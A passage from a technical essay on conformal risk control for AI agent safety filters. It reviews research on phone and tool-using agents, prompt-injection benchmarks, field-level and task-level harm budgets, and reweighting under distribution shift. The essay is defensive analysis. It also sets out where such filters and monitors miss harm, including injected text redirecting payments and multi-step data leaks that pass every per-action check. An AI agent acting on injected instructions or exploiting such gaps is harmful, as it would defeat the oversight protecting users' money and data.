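In tests on eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance and other fields, Khosravi and Huo's method stayed within the limit in all 480 simulated runs. Conformal risk control also stayed within it, but at the budgets they highlight it released nothing on six of the eight sets. This counts against conformal risk control less than it appears to, because the refusals probably come from using it to limit failures among released answers, a target for which its proof does not work. On one set of medical questions, the model failed 31.5% of the time and the budget was 20%. If the ordinary rule had been applied to failures per question, it would have accepted a threshold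 that let through about three fifths of all failures.

Khosravi and Huo also arranged the questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders. Their method again stayed within the limit in all 160 runs, but it released nothing in nine of the 16 orders, even though their abstract describes it as non-refusing in every setting. Conformal risk control also released nothing in nine orders and broke the limit in 36 of the 160 runs.

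## Counting harm by field, by action or by whole task

A conformal certificate limits the average of one loss over one kind of case, and whoever sets up the filter chooses both. In 2026, three research groups applied the conformal rule to AI agents and counted different things: single actions on a phone, single arguments of a tool call, and whole tasks. The theorem holds in each setting if the cases are exchangeable. But a company with a valid certificate can still suffer far more harm than it expected if the certificate limits a different quantity from the one it had in mind.

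### Harm per proposal and harm per executed action

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian scores each proposed action based on the action itself, the screen and the user's goal. Actions that score above the threshold go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider. Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen only as evidence, so a pop-up disguised as a system alert should not change the goal.

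The loss is the same as for the office agent, so the certificate limits harmful executions as a share of all proposals. Feng and colleagues say so, but in the next sentence they tell users that a 1% budget means "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". Autonomous actions are only the ones the filter executes. If it executes a share $c$ of proposals, the harmful share of executed actions can be as high as $\alpha/c$. For example, if the filter executes 200 of 1,000 proposals, a 1% budget permits ten harmful executions, which is 5% of the executed actions.

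The difference is small in the paper's tests, where the filter executes at least about 80% of actions, but it would be much larger with a poor score.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish marginal deployment risk, the average loss over all cases, from selective deployment risk, the average loss over only the cases the system acts on. They recommend marginal risk for someone with a fixed total budget for harm, such as a company that covers fraud losses from a reserve. Selective risk suits someone who wants only low-risk actions to run.

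Selective risk is harder to certify because the number of executed actions is random, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds only as the log grows without limit. Bai and Jin's guarantee holds for a log of any size and needs only exchangeability. They use the log to compute an evidence value $E \ge 0$ for each new action, chosen so that the average of $L \times E$ is at most 1, where $L$ is the harm the action would do. If the filter allows an action only when $E \ge 1/\alpha$, every allowed action has $\alpha E \ge 1$. Its harm is then at most $\alpha L E$, which averages at most $\alpha$, and this gives the marginal guarantee.

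The selective guarantee requires the filter to judge a batch of $m$ actions together. A standard rule from multiple testing allows $k$ of them if each has an evidence value of at least $m/(\alpha k)$, and the same argument then bounds the average harmful share of the allowed actions by $\alpha$. This could work for payments that wait in a queue overnight. It doesn't help an agent that needs an answer on each action before it can propose the next, because the selective and marginal risks are equal in a batch of one.

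### What CORA's tests measured

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 phone tasks involving harm, divided equally among harmful requests from the user, malicious text on the screen and mistakes by the agent. Without a filter, 3.58% of steps by AutoGLM, the agent that CORA filters, were harmful, compared with 4.37% with CORA. Its "goal achievement rate" was 44.4% without the filter and 79.8% with it. CORA did not lower the harm rate on these tasks; its advantage was that the agent got much more done at a similar harm rate.

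That case depends on the meaning of goal achievement, which the paper explains in two ways. The main text describes it as a task-level measure of whether interventions were correct. The appendix defines it as the share of steps executed, but by that definition an agent without a filter should score 100%, not 44.4%. The figures correspond to 79 and 44 out of 99, so they may be percentages of tasks.

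The harm rates are also puzzling. A filter that blocks actions matching a list of keywords raised AutoGLM's harm rate from 3.58% to 24.37%, although blocking an action cannot by itself add a harmful one. For GPT-5 mini, the reported harm rate among executed steps (0.34%) is lower than the rate among all steps (0.40%), which is impossible under the paper's definitions. I give these comparisons little weight in either direction.

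The 4.37% is also observed compliance at best. Feng and colleagues deliberately kept the 150 tasks separate from the process that generated the calibration data, which makes the test harder but means the theorem doesn't apply to it.

A second evaluation adds 150 harmless tasks and gives them the same total weight as the original tasks. The new tasks contain no harmful steps, so adding them halves every system's harm rate without improving how any system handles harmful steps. CORA's rate falls to 2.19% and AutoGLM's to 1.79%.

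The clearest test of the threshold uses 1,075 held-out actions and a 5% budget. The conformal rule set a threshold of 0.952, at which 90.0% of the actions ran and 2.42% were both executed and harmful. When Feng and colleagues tested the Diagnostician, a second model, at this threshold, 93.3% of the actions ran and the harm rate was 5.67%, above the budget. If both results describe the same 1,075 actions, the Diagnostician released 36 actions that the threshold had blocked, and 35 of them were harmful. The certificate covers only the threshold, so if another component can execute actions the threshold rejected, the company has to calibrate the two together.

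### Why rare fields need their own limit

Even a correct limit on harmful actions can be too coarse, because an attacker may need to change only one part of an action. An email, for example, has a recipient, a body and perhaps an attachment. Text from an outsider can reasonably influence the body of a reply, but it should rarely determine who receives the reply.

In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman and colleagues therefore sort the arguments, or fields, of a tool call into roles and set a separate threshold for each role. Target fields hold destinations, such as a recipient or a payment account, credential fields hold passwords and keys, command fields hold instructions to run, and content fields hold ordinary text. A field counts as violated if untrusted text has changed its value against the user's intent. Each field's score measures how much more its value resembles the untrusted text than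 the user's request. If the score is above the threshold, the filter restores a trusted value where one exists, and otherwise stops or asks a person.

Let $p_r$ be the share of all fields that have role $r$, and $V(r)$ the share of those fields that are both violated and allowed. The overall violation rate is the weighted average of the rates for the roles. If a certificate keeps it within $\alpha$, then

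$$p_r V(r) \le \sum_{s} p_s V(s) \le \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V(r) \le \frac{\alpha}{p_r}.$$

The first step holds because no term in the sum is negative. The bound is exact when every violation falls on role $r$, as one would expect from an attacker who wants to redirect payments. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, about 12% of fields were targets, so an overall limit of 1% permits a violation rate of about 8% on them. The office agent's 10% error rate on payments comes from the same bound with $p_r = 0.1$.

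Tightening the overall limit is an inefficient way to protect targets. Rahman and colleagues compare two scenarios in which the filter sees the same scores and the same average loss per call. In one, every violated field is a recipient, and in the other, every violated field is body text. A filter that learns only from those averages must behave identically in both. To guarantee 1% on targets, it therefore has to keep the overall rate at 0.12%, even in the body-text scenario, where no target is violated. The conformal rule needs at least 833 labelled cases for a limit that low, while a separate threshold for targets needs only 99 labelled target fields.

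The worst example comes from InjecAgent, a benchmark of tool-using agents facing injected instructions. With GPT-4o-mini and an overall budget of 10%, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, yet the filter let through every attacked target field. The attacks seem to have touched so few fields that allowing all of them kept the overall rate well under budget. With a separate threshold for each role, the filter let through no target violations.

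On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks, an overall budget of 10% led to violations in 10.5% of GPT-4o's target fields. Rahman and colleagues also tried weighting the overall loss towards risky or rare roles, with a target limit of 1%. Across six language models, these single-threshold filters either exceeded the limit, with violation rates as high as 21.2%, or reduced task completion to 0.4% on one model. The separate thresholds kept target violations between 0% and 0.3%.

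The agent completed 35.1% of tasks without a filter, 9.9% when the filter rejected every flagged call, and 25.2% when it restored trusted values instead. The filter also changed or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields. Some of this interference probably comes from the score, because an account number copied from a genuine invoice also resembles untrusted text. All the completion rates are estimates from recorded runs, in which the agent could not try another approach after a call was blocked.

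### Credentials too rare to certify

Using separate thresholds leaves less of the log for calibrating each one. Each model had between 145 and 531 target fields for calibration, enough for a 1% limit. With 145 fields, the threshold had to block every violated field in the log, and with 531 it could let through at most four.

Credential fields were much rarer, with 0 to 22 per calibration set. Averaged over 20 random splits, the smallest limit the conformal rule can support for them ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which gave them enough fields for a 1% certificate on every model.

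That certificate covers the pool as a whole, so the dilution bound applies again within it. GPT-4o's pool had roughly 500 calibration fields, of which 8 to 22 were credentials. A 1% limit on the pool is therefore compatible with a violation rate on credentials as high as 23% if there were 22 of them, or 62% if there were 8. No credential violations got through in the tests, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that result. Rahman and colleagues calculate that certifying a 1% limit on credentials with 95% confidence needs about 300 credential fields. They had about 91 across all six models, which supports a limit of about 3%.

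A rate can also be low because attacks are rare. $V(r)$ counts all fields with a given role, attacked or not. In the AgentDojo tests, between 85% and 94% of the target fields were under attack, so the rate among attacked fields was nearly the same as the rate among all target fields. But a company where attackers reach only one recipient field in 200 would satisfy a 1% limit with a filter that stopped no attacks. If the company calibrates only on attacked fields, the certificate limits the share of attacks that get through, however common attacks are, but the company then needs a log with enough attacks in it.

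Counting fields can also overstate the evidence. If one task produces five recipient fields, they may all be right or wrong together, and treating them as independent makes the high-probability version of the certificate too optimistic. Rahman and colleagues suggest keeping one randomly chosen field of each role per task, or counting a task as a single loss if any field of that role was violated and allowed.

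### Harm that no single action contains

The certificate for fields doesn't cover the choice of tool or the order of calls. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate file, copies a line of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. Reading the file and writing the note were both part of the job, and the email may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the note's text came from. CORA's reviewers labelled each step using only the goal, the current screen and the proposed action, so they could easily have passed all three of these steps.

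Yu and colleagues' method, Conformal Agent Risk Budget (CARB), counts harm by whole task. The filter scores each proposed action and ends the task at the first score above the threshold, leaving the rest to a person or a sandbox. A ledger defines in advance which events count as harm, such as private data reaching an outside recipient or a payment made on an injected instruction. The task has loss 1 if any such event occurred before the stop, even if the agent later repairs the damage, and 0 otherwise.

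A higher threshold lets the task run longer, which can only add events to the ledger. The loss is therefore monotone, and the conformal rule applies with tasks as the cases. The actions within a task can depend on each other in any way, because only the tasks need to be exchangeable. Opoku and Banahene (2026) also calibrate on whole runs in *ToolChain-CRC*. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues similarly calibrate the pooled answer of a group of language models that debate a question, instead of each model's answer.

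Counting harm by whole task gives fewer examples than counting it by action. If the office agent takes ten actions per task, its 500 logged actions make up only 50 tasks, and the smallest budget the rule can support rises from 0.2% to 2%.

Counting steps instead can make the harm look much smaller. Suppose every task has 20 steps, and 30% of tasks leak data, only at the last step. The share of harmful steps is 5% in those tasks and 0% in the others, or 1.5% on average. A 5% limit on harmful steps would allow this, even though 30% of tasks leak data.

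Yu and colleagues found the same effect in AgentDojo. They recorded 984 tasks without a filter for each of two language models. Harm occurred in 130 tasks with Qwen2.5-14B and 221 with Qwen3-14B. They then split the tasks at random 200 times, using half for calibration and half for testing. Their per-step rule limits the harmful share of the steps executed in each task. The table compares this rule with a version of CARB that scores each action together with a random selection of earlier steps.

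| Model and budget | Harmful share of steps, per-step rule | Tasks with harm, per-step rule | Tasks with harm, no filter | Tasks with harm, CARB | Tasks stopped, CARB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% | 4.1% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% |

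The per-step rule stayed within its budget every time, but in three of the four settings, as many tasks contained harm as with no filter. The per-step rule also used less information than CARB, since it scored each action without any history, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the counting unit. It also doesn't test CORA, which divides by all proposals and uses a trained score. But the arithmetic of the 20-step example doesn't depend on the score and is enough to explain how the per-step rule could accept so much harm.

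CARB kept the average within the budget by stopping many tasks. With Qwen3 and a 5% budget, it stopped nearly all of them. With Qwen2.5 and the same budget, the agent completed 16.8% of tasks on its own, compared with 43.6% without a filter.

G-CARB tries to reduce this problem by scoring each action using only the earlier steps linked to it through shared identifiers and reused text. At budgets of 5% and 10%, this roughly halved the number of records the filter read, and the agent completed more tasks than with the full history in three of the four settings. But a random selection of the same number of records did about as well. Yu and colleagues' score rises whenever the history contains private data or injected text, even if unrelated to the current action, so leaving out almost any records prevents some needless stops.

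The links mattered more in a set of 320 artificial tasks, of which 80 contained a leak and 240 were harmless but resembled one. Every version of the filter stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless tasks, while the version with the full history stopped a third of them and the random version stopped two thirds.

All of these harm rates depend on the ledger, which Yu and colleagues have not checked against human judgments. It can miss a leak if the agent paraphrases the private text. The certificate limits only the harm that the ledger records, so a missed event counts as zero harm in the calibration, however serious it is.

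### When a replayed log predicts live stopping

Yu and colleagues calibrated their filters on recorded tasks rather than live ones. For each threshold, they replayed every task up to the first action the filter would have rejected and counted the harm before that point. This lets a company test many thresholds on one log, but it assumes that a live agent would have taken the same actions up to the stop.

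Yu and colleagues prove that it would if the filter has no effect on the run before its first rejection, receives the same information live as in the replay, and ends the run at that rejection. In the proof, the live run and the replay start in the same state, so the agent proposes the same first action and the filter gives it the same score. If the filter allows the action, the agent receives the same result and proposes the same second action, and so on until the first rejection.

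The proof uses the same random draws for both runs. A live agent makes new draws, so an individual task can turn out differently. The average harm before stopping is still the same as in the replay if the tasks and their environment have not changed.

A filter that warns the agent, edits its instructions or asks it to try again breaks the condition. CORA's Diagnostician sends agents back to reconsider, but its training and calibration data came from agents running without such interventions. Once the filter has intervened, the agent may propose actions that the recorded runs don't cover. This may partly explain why AutoGLM's harm rate was higher with CORA than without it. The same problem arises if the office agent carries on after an employee rejects a payment, perhaps by proposing to split the invoice in two. A company with such a filter needs to collect its calibration tasks with the filter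 switched on.

Yu and colleagues also ran the filter live at one threshold on 64 AgentDojo tasks. All 135 scores and decisions matched the ones they recomputed from the record, so the live and replay programs agreed. The filter stopped 22 of the 48 tasks with an attack and 7 of the 16 without, and one attacked task reached a harmful event. With only 64 selected tasks, the run provides little evidence about the harm rate in an office.

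### How 0.1% per action grows over 100 actions

A company might prefer to keep a certificate for single actions and work out the risk of a task from it. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of being both executed and harmful, and a task takes 100 actions. If the chance stays at 0.1% at every action, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, the probability of at least one harmful action is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

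Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, sets out the assumptions the formula needs. An ordinary conformal certificate limits the average risk of an action, not its risk given that no earlier action was harmful, so the formula doesn't follow from it. The certificate does imply that the risk of the task is at most the sum of the risks of its actions, however the failures depend on one another. That limit is 10% here, because a hundred actions at 0.1% each produce 0.1 harmful actions per task on average, and the share of tasks with at least one can't be higher than that average.

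The true figure can be far lower if failures cluster in the same tasks. If one task in a thousand fails at every action and the others never fail, the risk is 0.1% per action and also 0.1% per task. The next table gives the range for tasks of different lengths.

| Actions per task | Failures all fall in the same tasks | Risk stays at 0.1% after every safe action | No task has more than one failure |
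|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63.2% | 100% |

This calculation should include only actions that could do harm. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) makes the same point about its own version, which counts safety-critical opportunities instead of conversation turns. If 90 of the 100 actions are harmless and each of the other ten has a 0.1% risk, the risk of the task is about 1%. But if 0.1% is the average over all 100 actions, the risk of the task can still be as high as 10%, all of it from those ten.

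Measuring how often actions fail together could in principle justify a lower figure than the sum of their risks. For two actions, the exact risk that at least one fails is the sum of their risks minus the probability that both fail. For three actions, Li shows that subtracting all three pairwise overlaps can understate the risk. If the three always fail together, with probability 0.1%, this calculation gives $0.3\% - 0.3\% = 0$. A valid version subtracts only overlaps that link the actions without forming a loop. For three actions, that means two overlaps, which gives the correct 0.1% here.

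The practical gain was small in Li's experiments on a system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. With a large enough sample, checking directly whether either stage had failed gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the simple sum. Combining separate certificates for the two stages with a measured overlap gave a bound 0.6% tighter on average.

To keep harm to at most 1% of its 100-action tasks without assuming anything about clustering, a company would need to limit the risk of each action to 0.01%. The conformal rule needs 9,999 labelled actions for that. Calibrating on whole tasks needs 99 labelled tasks, or 9,900 actions, so counting by action takes about as much logging. It also doesn't protect against the emailed note, where every action passes its own check and the risks sum to zero.

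## Reweighting the calibration data when inputs change

Suppose the company takes on many new suppliers, and payments rise from 10% of the office agent's proposals to 50%. Individual emails and invoices look the same as before, but a new action is now five times as likely as a logged one to be a payment. The new action is therefore not exchangeable with the logged ones, and ordinary conformal risk control loses its guarantee.

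A change in inputs can push the average loss well above the budget. In an extreme version of the log, all 25 harmful actions were payments. Under a 2% budget, the ordinary rule lets through nine of them. If no scores tie, a new payment gets through and does harm when it is one of the ten lowest-scoring harmful payments among 51, which has a probability of 10/51, or 19.6%. The average loss is therefore 1.96% when payments make up a tenth of proposals, and it rises to 9.8% when they make up half.

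Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving some logged cases more weight than others. They assume covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of each kind of input changes but the chance of harm given the input does not. If $X$ is all the information the filter receives about a proposal and $Y$ records whether the proposal is harmful, the logged cases come from $P_X \times P_{Y|X}$ and the new case is drawn independently from $\tilde P_X \times P_{Y|X}$.

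The likelihood-ratio weight of an input is how much more likely it is in deployment than in the log:

$$w(x) = \frac{\tilde P_X(x)}{P_X(x)}.$$

For the office agent, a payment has weight $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and an email has weight $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.556$. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 9 and 1 would give the same result.

### The weighted rule and why it works

The weighted rule uses the largest threshold $\lambda$ that satisfies

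$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,L_i(\lambda) + w(X_{n+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i) + w(X_{n+1})} \le \alpha.$$

When all weights equal 1, this is the ordinary rule. The new action's loss is still unknown, so the rule again counts it as 1, but now multiplies it by that action's weight. The threshold therefore depends on the action the agent has just proposed.

The proof replaces exchangeability with a looser condition that Tibshirani and colleagues call weighted exchangeability. Cases are weighted exchangeable if their joint density is a product of one weight function for each position and a remaining factor that does not depend on the order:

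$$f(z_1,\dots,z_{n+1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i(z_i)\cdot g(z_1,\dots,z_{n+1}).$$

Under covariate shift, the weight functions for the logged positions all equal 1, and the one for the last position is $w$.

Now imagine seeing the 501 cases in a heap, without knowing which is the new one. Every ordering that puts case $i$ last has a density proportional to $w(x_i)$, because the factor $g$ is the same for all orderings. The probability that case $i$ is the new one is therefore

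$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(x_j)}.$$

Any payment in the heap is nine times as likely to be the new case as any email.

The rest follows the proof for conformal risk control, with a weighted average of the 501 losses in place of the plain one. The threshold $\lambda^*$ is now the largest at which this weighted average is within the budget. It depends only on the heap, so the expected loss of the new case at $\lambda^*$ is exactly the weighted average there. Tibshirani and colleagues give the argument for prediction sets, where the loss comes from a missed answer instead of an executed harmful action.

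### What the payments cost

The weights in the office log add up to 500, half from the 50 payments and half from the 450 emails, so each payment has a weight of 5 and each email about 0.556. When the agent proposes a payment, the total rises to 505, and a 2% budget allows 10.1 of it to be harmful. The proposed payment uses 5 of that, and the remaining 5.1 is enough for one harmful logged payment or nine harmful logged emails. When the agent proposes an email, the email uses only 0.556, which leaves enough for one harmful logged payment and eight harmful logged emails. The threshold is therefore stricter for payments than for emails.

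In the extreme log, the rule lets through one harmful payment instead of nine. The probability that a new payment is harmful and gets executed is then 2/51, and since half of all proposals are payments, the average loss is 1.96%. The guarantee still applies to the average over all proposals, so the rate on payments alone can reach twice the budget.

A payment can't go through at all if its own weight exceeds the budget. The smallest budget that permits any payment is

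$$\frac{5}{500 + 5} \approx 0.99\%,$$

compared with 1/501, or 0.2%, before the change. For emails the figure is 0.11%. A company that set a budget of 0.5% would find that the filter went on passing emails and stopped every payment, even if no logged action had ever done harm.

The weights also make the log less informative overall. Statisticians often summarise this with the effective sample size,

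$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2} = \frac{500^2}{50\times 5^2 + 450\times 0.556^2} \approx 180.$$

The 500 weighted cases are roughly as informative as 180 unweighted ones. The formula is a rule of thumb, and using it to set a minimum budget can be misleading. It would give a minimum of 1/181, or 0.55%, which is about the average of the minimum budgets for payments and emails, but payments need nearly twice that.

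If only the balance between payments and emails changes, separate thresholds for the two groups need no weights, because a limit that holds within each group also holds for every mixture of them. The lowest limit that 50 logged payments can support, 1/51, contributes 0.98% to the overall average when payments are half of proposals, which is almost the same as the weighted rule's minimum. Neither method can make up for the log having only 50 payments.

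### Estimating the weights

The office example assumes the company knows the new mix exactly. Usually it would have to estimate the weights, and Tibshirani and colleagues show how to do this with unlabelled inputs. The company trains a classifier to tell logged proposals from recent ones. If the classifier gives a proposal a probability $\hat p(x)$ of being recent, the estimated weight is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$. The company doesn't need to know whether the recent proposals were harmful, which helps when fraud takes weeks to surface.

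They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by sections of aircraft wing, each with five input variables. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a model to a quarter of the data, calibrated it on another quarter, and drew a deliberately skewed test set from the rest. They aimed for 90% of prediction intervals to contain the true noise level. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% without the skew and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true likelihood ratio brought coverage back to 90.8%, and weighting by estimated ratios gave 91.0%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with the true weights than with the ordinary method on unskewed data. Running the ordinary method on unskewed data with only $n_{\text{eff}}$ calibration cases produced almost the same variation as the true weights, which supports the rule of thumb.

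This test was favourable because there were only five inputs and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the skew the researchers had built in. A proposal from the office agent is higher-dimensional, since it includes an invoice, an email thread and a payment history. *Conformal Policy Control* calls estimating such ratios in high dimensions ill-posed and points out that the resulting errors void the guarantee.

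The size of the damage depends on where the harm is. The next table shows the results of the weighted rule on the extreme log, with a 2% budget, when the true payment share is 50% and the company assumes various shares.

| Payment share the company assumes | Weight of a payment | Harmful logged payments permitted | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no reweighting) | 1 | 9 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 4.9% |
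| 30% | 3 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 50% (correct) | 5 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 70% | 7 | 0 | 1.0% |

Partial reweighting removes most of the excess here. Overestimating the share of payments is safe in this table only because payments cause all the harm. If emails caused it instead, overestimating that share would be dangerous.

When a simple cause drives the change, the company can avoid estimating a complicated ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues consider a low-dimensional variable that affects the inputs, such as ancestry affecting a person's genetic measurements. If the variable's distribution changes but the distribution of inputs given the variable does not, the variable's likelihood ratio is the correct weight. The office agent's weights of 5 and 0.556, for example, depend only on the type of action and are correct as long as the payments are of the same sort as before.

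### Inputs the log doesn't contain

The weighted guarantee requires that every input possible in deployment was also possible when the company collected the log. If the agent starts signing contracts, which it never did before, the likelihood ratio for a contract is infinite. The contract's own weight then dominates the sum, and the rule blocks the contract at any budget below 100%, which the company might find quite acceptable.

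An estimated weight may hide the problem. In the aircraft-wing test, one classifier was certain that about 2% of cases came from the skewed set, which gave them infinite weights. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight could exceed 99. This is a sensible numerical fix for rare inputs, but not for kinds of input that are missing from the log. Suppose a log of 5,000 actions contains no contracts and has weights that add up to about 5,000. A new contract with a weight of 99 would account for only 1.94% of the new total, so a filter with a 2% budget would approve it if its score were low enough.

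When weights are based on too few features, their failures can be even harder to notice. If the company starts paying suppliers in a country where it has never done business, those payments receive a weight of 5, the same as payments to the local printer, and nothing in the calculation shows that they are new.

### When the same input becomes more dangerous

Covariate shift also requires the chance of harm given the input to stay the same. Suppose criminals obtain genuine invoice templates from a supplier, and every kind of payment becomes twice as likely to be fraudulent without looking any different. The average loss doubles at every threshold, so a filter calibrated to 2% can have an average loss of 4%. The inputs are as common as before, so unlabelled data cannot reveal the change. Every likelihood-ratio weight is 1, and the effective sample size is still 500.

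The company can discover it only from outcomes, either by labelling new cases or with the online correction of the next section. Changes of this kind seem particularly likely for payments, since fraudsters try to make harmful invoices resemble harmless ones. (Attackers who choose their inputs after studying the filter raise further problems, which a later section takes up.)

### How much coverage an unknown drift can cost

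*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of the guarantee remains when nobody knows how the data have changed. The user assigns each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1 in advance, typically giving recent cases more weight, and the new case always has weight 1. Because these weights do not depend on the contents of the cases, they require no model of the shift.

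The theorem uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of cases, including the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. The coverage lost, compared with exchangeable data, is at most

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

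For the filter, this bound limits how far the average loss can exceed the budget, and it needs no assumption about the cases. If they are exchangeable, a swap does not change their distribution, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds whatever weights the user fixed. Barber and colleagues note that likelihood-ratio weighting has no guarantee when no shift has occurred but the estimated ratios wrongly indicate one.

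Suppose that the distribution of proposals shifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation from one action to the next. For independent cases, the distance after a swap is at most twice the distance between the two cases' distributions. With equal weights on 500 logged cases, the bound on the excess is about 5 percentage points. If the company reduces the weight by 1% for each step into the past, so that $w_i = 0.99^{\,n+1-i}$, the bound falls to about 1.9 points, but the effective sample size drops to 196 and the smallest possible budget rises to 1%.

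Barber and colleagues show the benefit on data about electricity use in Australia. Over a long stretch, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to 90%.

The bound rarely gives a company a usable number, because the company would need to know the distances. The 0.0001 above is invented. To measure the real figure, the company would have to compare the full distributions of old and new cases, including whether they are harmful, but it sees only one case from each moment. Even a distance of 0.01 between the logged cases and the new one permits an excess of about two percentage points over a budget of 1%, and 500 cases are far too few to detect such a difference among complicated proposals.

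The bound can also be very pessimistic. When payments rise from 10% to 50%, each swap distance is 0.4, so the bound for the ordinary rule allows an excess of 40 percentage points, while the actual excess in the extreme log was 7.8 points. A sharper version of the theorem depends only on the scores the method uses, not on the complete cases. For this filter, only the scores of harmful actions matter, and the sharper bound is 20 points.

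Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum of distances is small. Qualitative knowledge, such as a belief that the drift is gradual, may be enough to choose sensible weights, but it isn't enough to certify a limit of 1%.

### Similarity weights in ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene weight logged runs by how closely they resemble the current one. Their method, ToolChain-CRC, is for agents that retrieve documents and call tools. It summarises each complete run as a list of numbers $z$, which can cover the request, the retrieved evidence, the tool calls and the answer. The weight of logged run $i$ for the current run or group of runs $t$ is proportional to

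$$\exp\{-d(z_i, z_t)/h\},$$

where $d$ is a distance and $h$ determines how quickly the weight falls off.

These weights are not likelihood ratios. When the new proposal is a payment, they would give more weight to logged payments whether payments made up 10% or 50% of new proposals. The proof from weighted exchangeability therefore does not apply, so Opoku and Banahene instead assume that the average loss under the current distribution differs from the one under the weighted log by at most $L \cdot W_1$. Here $L$ is a constant and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In other words, runs that look alike must fail at similar rates. This assumption would be hard to satisfy for a fraudulent invoice that differs from a genuine one only in the account number, because most numerical summaries would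 make the two look alike.

If the weighted loss rate in the log is at most $\alpha - \epsilon$, the theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the true risk is at most $\alpha + L\,W_1$. The margin is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $m$ is the number of candidate thresholds.

Their experiments calibrate the agent under stable conditions and then make retrieval and tools less reliable. The target is for at most 8% of all runs to be both accepted and wrong. The table compares three ways of calibrating, with rates measured after the change.

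| Experiment | Final answer only | Whole run, unweighted | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Retrieval and tool stress test | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Retrieval on public reading-comprehension questions | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scripted question-answering agent | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Live agent loop | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

In the first four experiments, scoring the whole run accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and reweighting adds little. Opoku and Banahene repeated the simulated tests with 20 random seeds and found the same pattern. In another stress test, they compared versions of the method with parts removed. Adding similarity weights to the unweighted whole-run rule reduced the rate from 0.4% to 0.3%, and adding the penalty for a small effective sample size reduced it to 0.2%. The share of runs the filter stopped rose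 from 87.0% to 88.2% and then 90.4%, so some of the gain comes from accepting fewer runs.

The live loop is the only test that strongly supports the full method. It ran real retrieval over public text with deterministic tools, but without a commercial language model. ToolChain-CRC was the only method to meet the target in this test. After the change, it stopped 86.4% of the tasks and accepted the other 13.6%. If the 5.5% follows the paper's definition of the loss, about two in five accepted runs were wrong.

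The theorem gives little support to the 5.5%. The mean effective sample size in the live test was about 321. At that size, with $\delta = 10\%$ and only ten candidate thresholds, the margin $\epsilon$ is 8.5%, which exceeds the 8% target. A filter that followed the theorem would have accepted nothing, so the filter met the target in this test without the theorem's guarantee.

Opoku and Banahene try to measure the drift term, and their result shows how hard it is to use. In a separate audit, they estimated $L$ at 0.246, using the 90th percentile of slopes between groups of calibration runs. After the change, the median allowance for drift and sampling error together was 67.5 percentage points, on top of an 8% target. The observed rate was 0.3%, with 97.7% of runs stopped. Even that allowance may be too small, because they replace the Wasserstein distance with the distance between the averages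 of the two groups. Two sets of runs can have the same average but differ greatly, for instance if half the new invoices are unusually large and half unusually small. They present the allowance as a warning signal, which seems the right use for it.

### When the agent causes the shift

An agent can change the mix of proposals without any change in the outside world. Suppose the company retrains the office agent on its log, and the new version handles invoices that the old one passed to an employee. The distribution of its proposals then depends on the logged cases. Ordinary covariate shift does not cover this, because it assumes that the new distribution is independent of the log.

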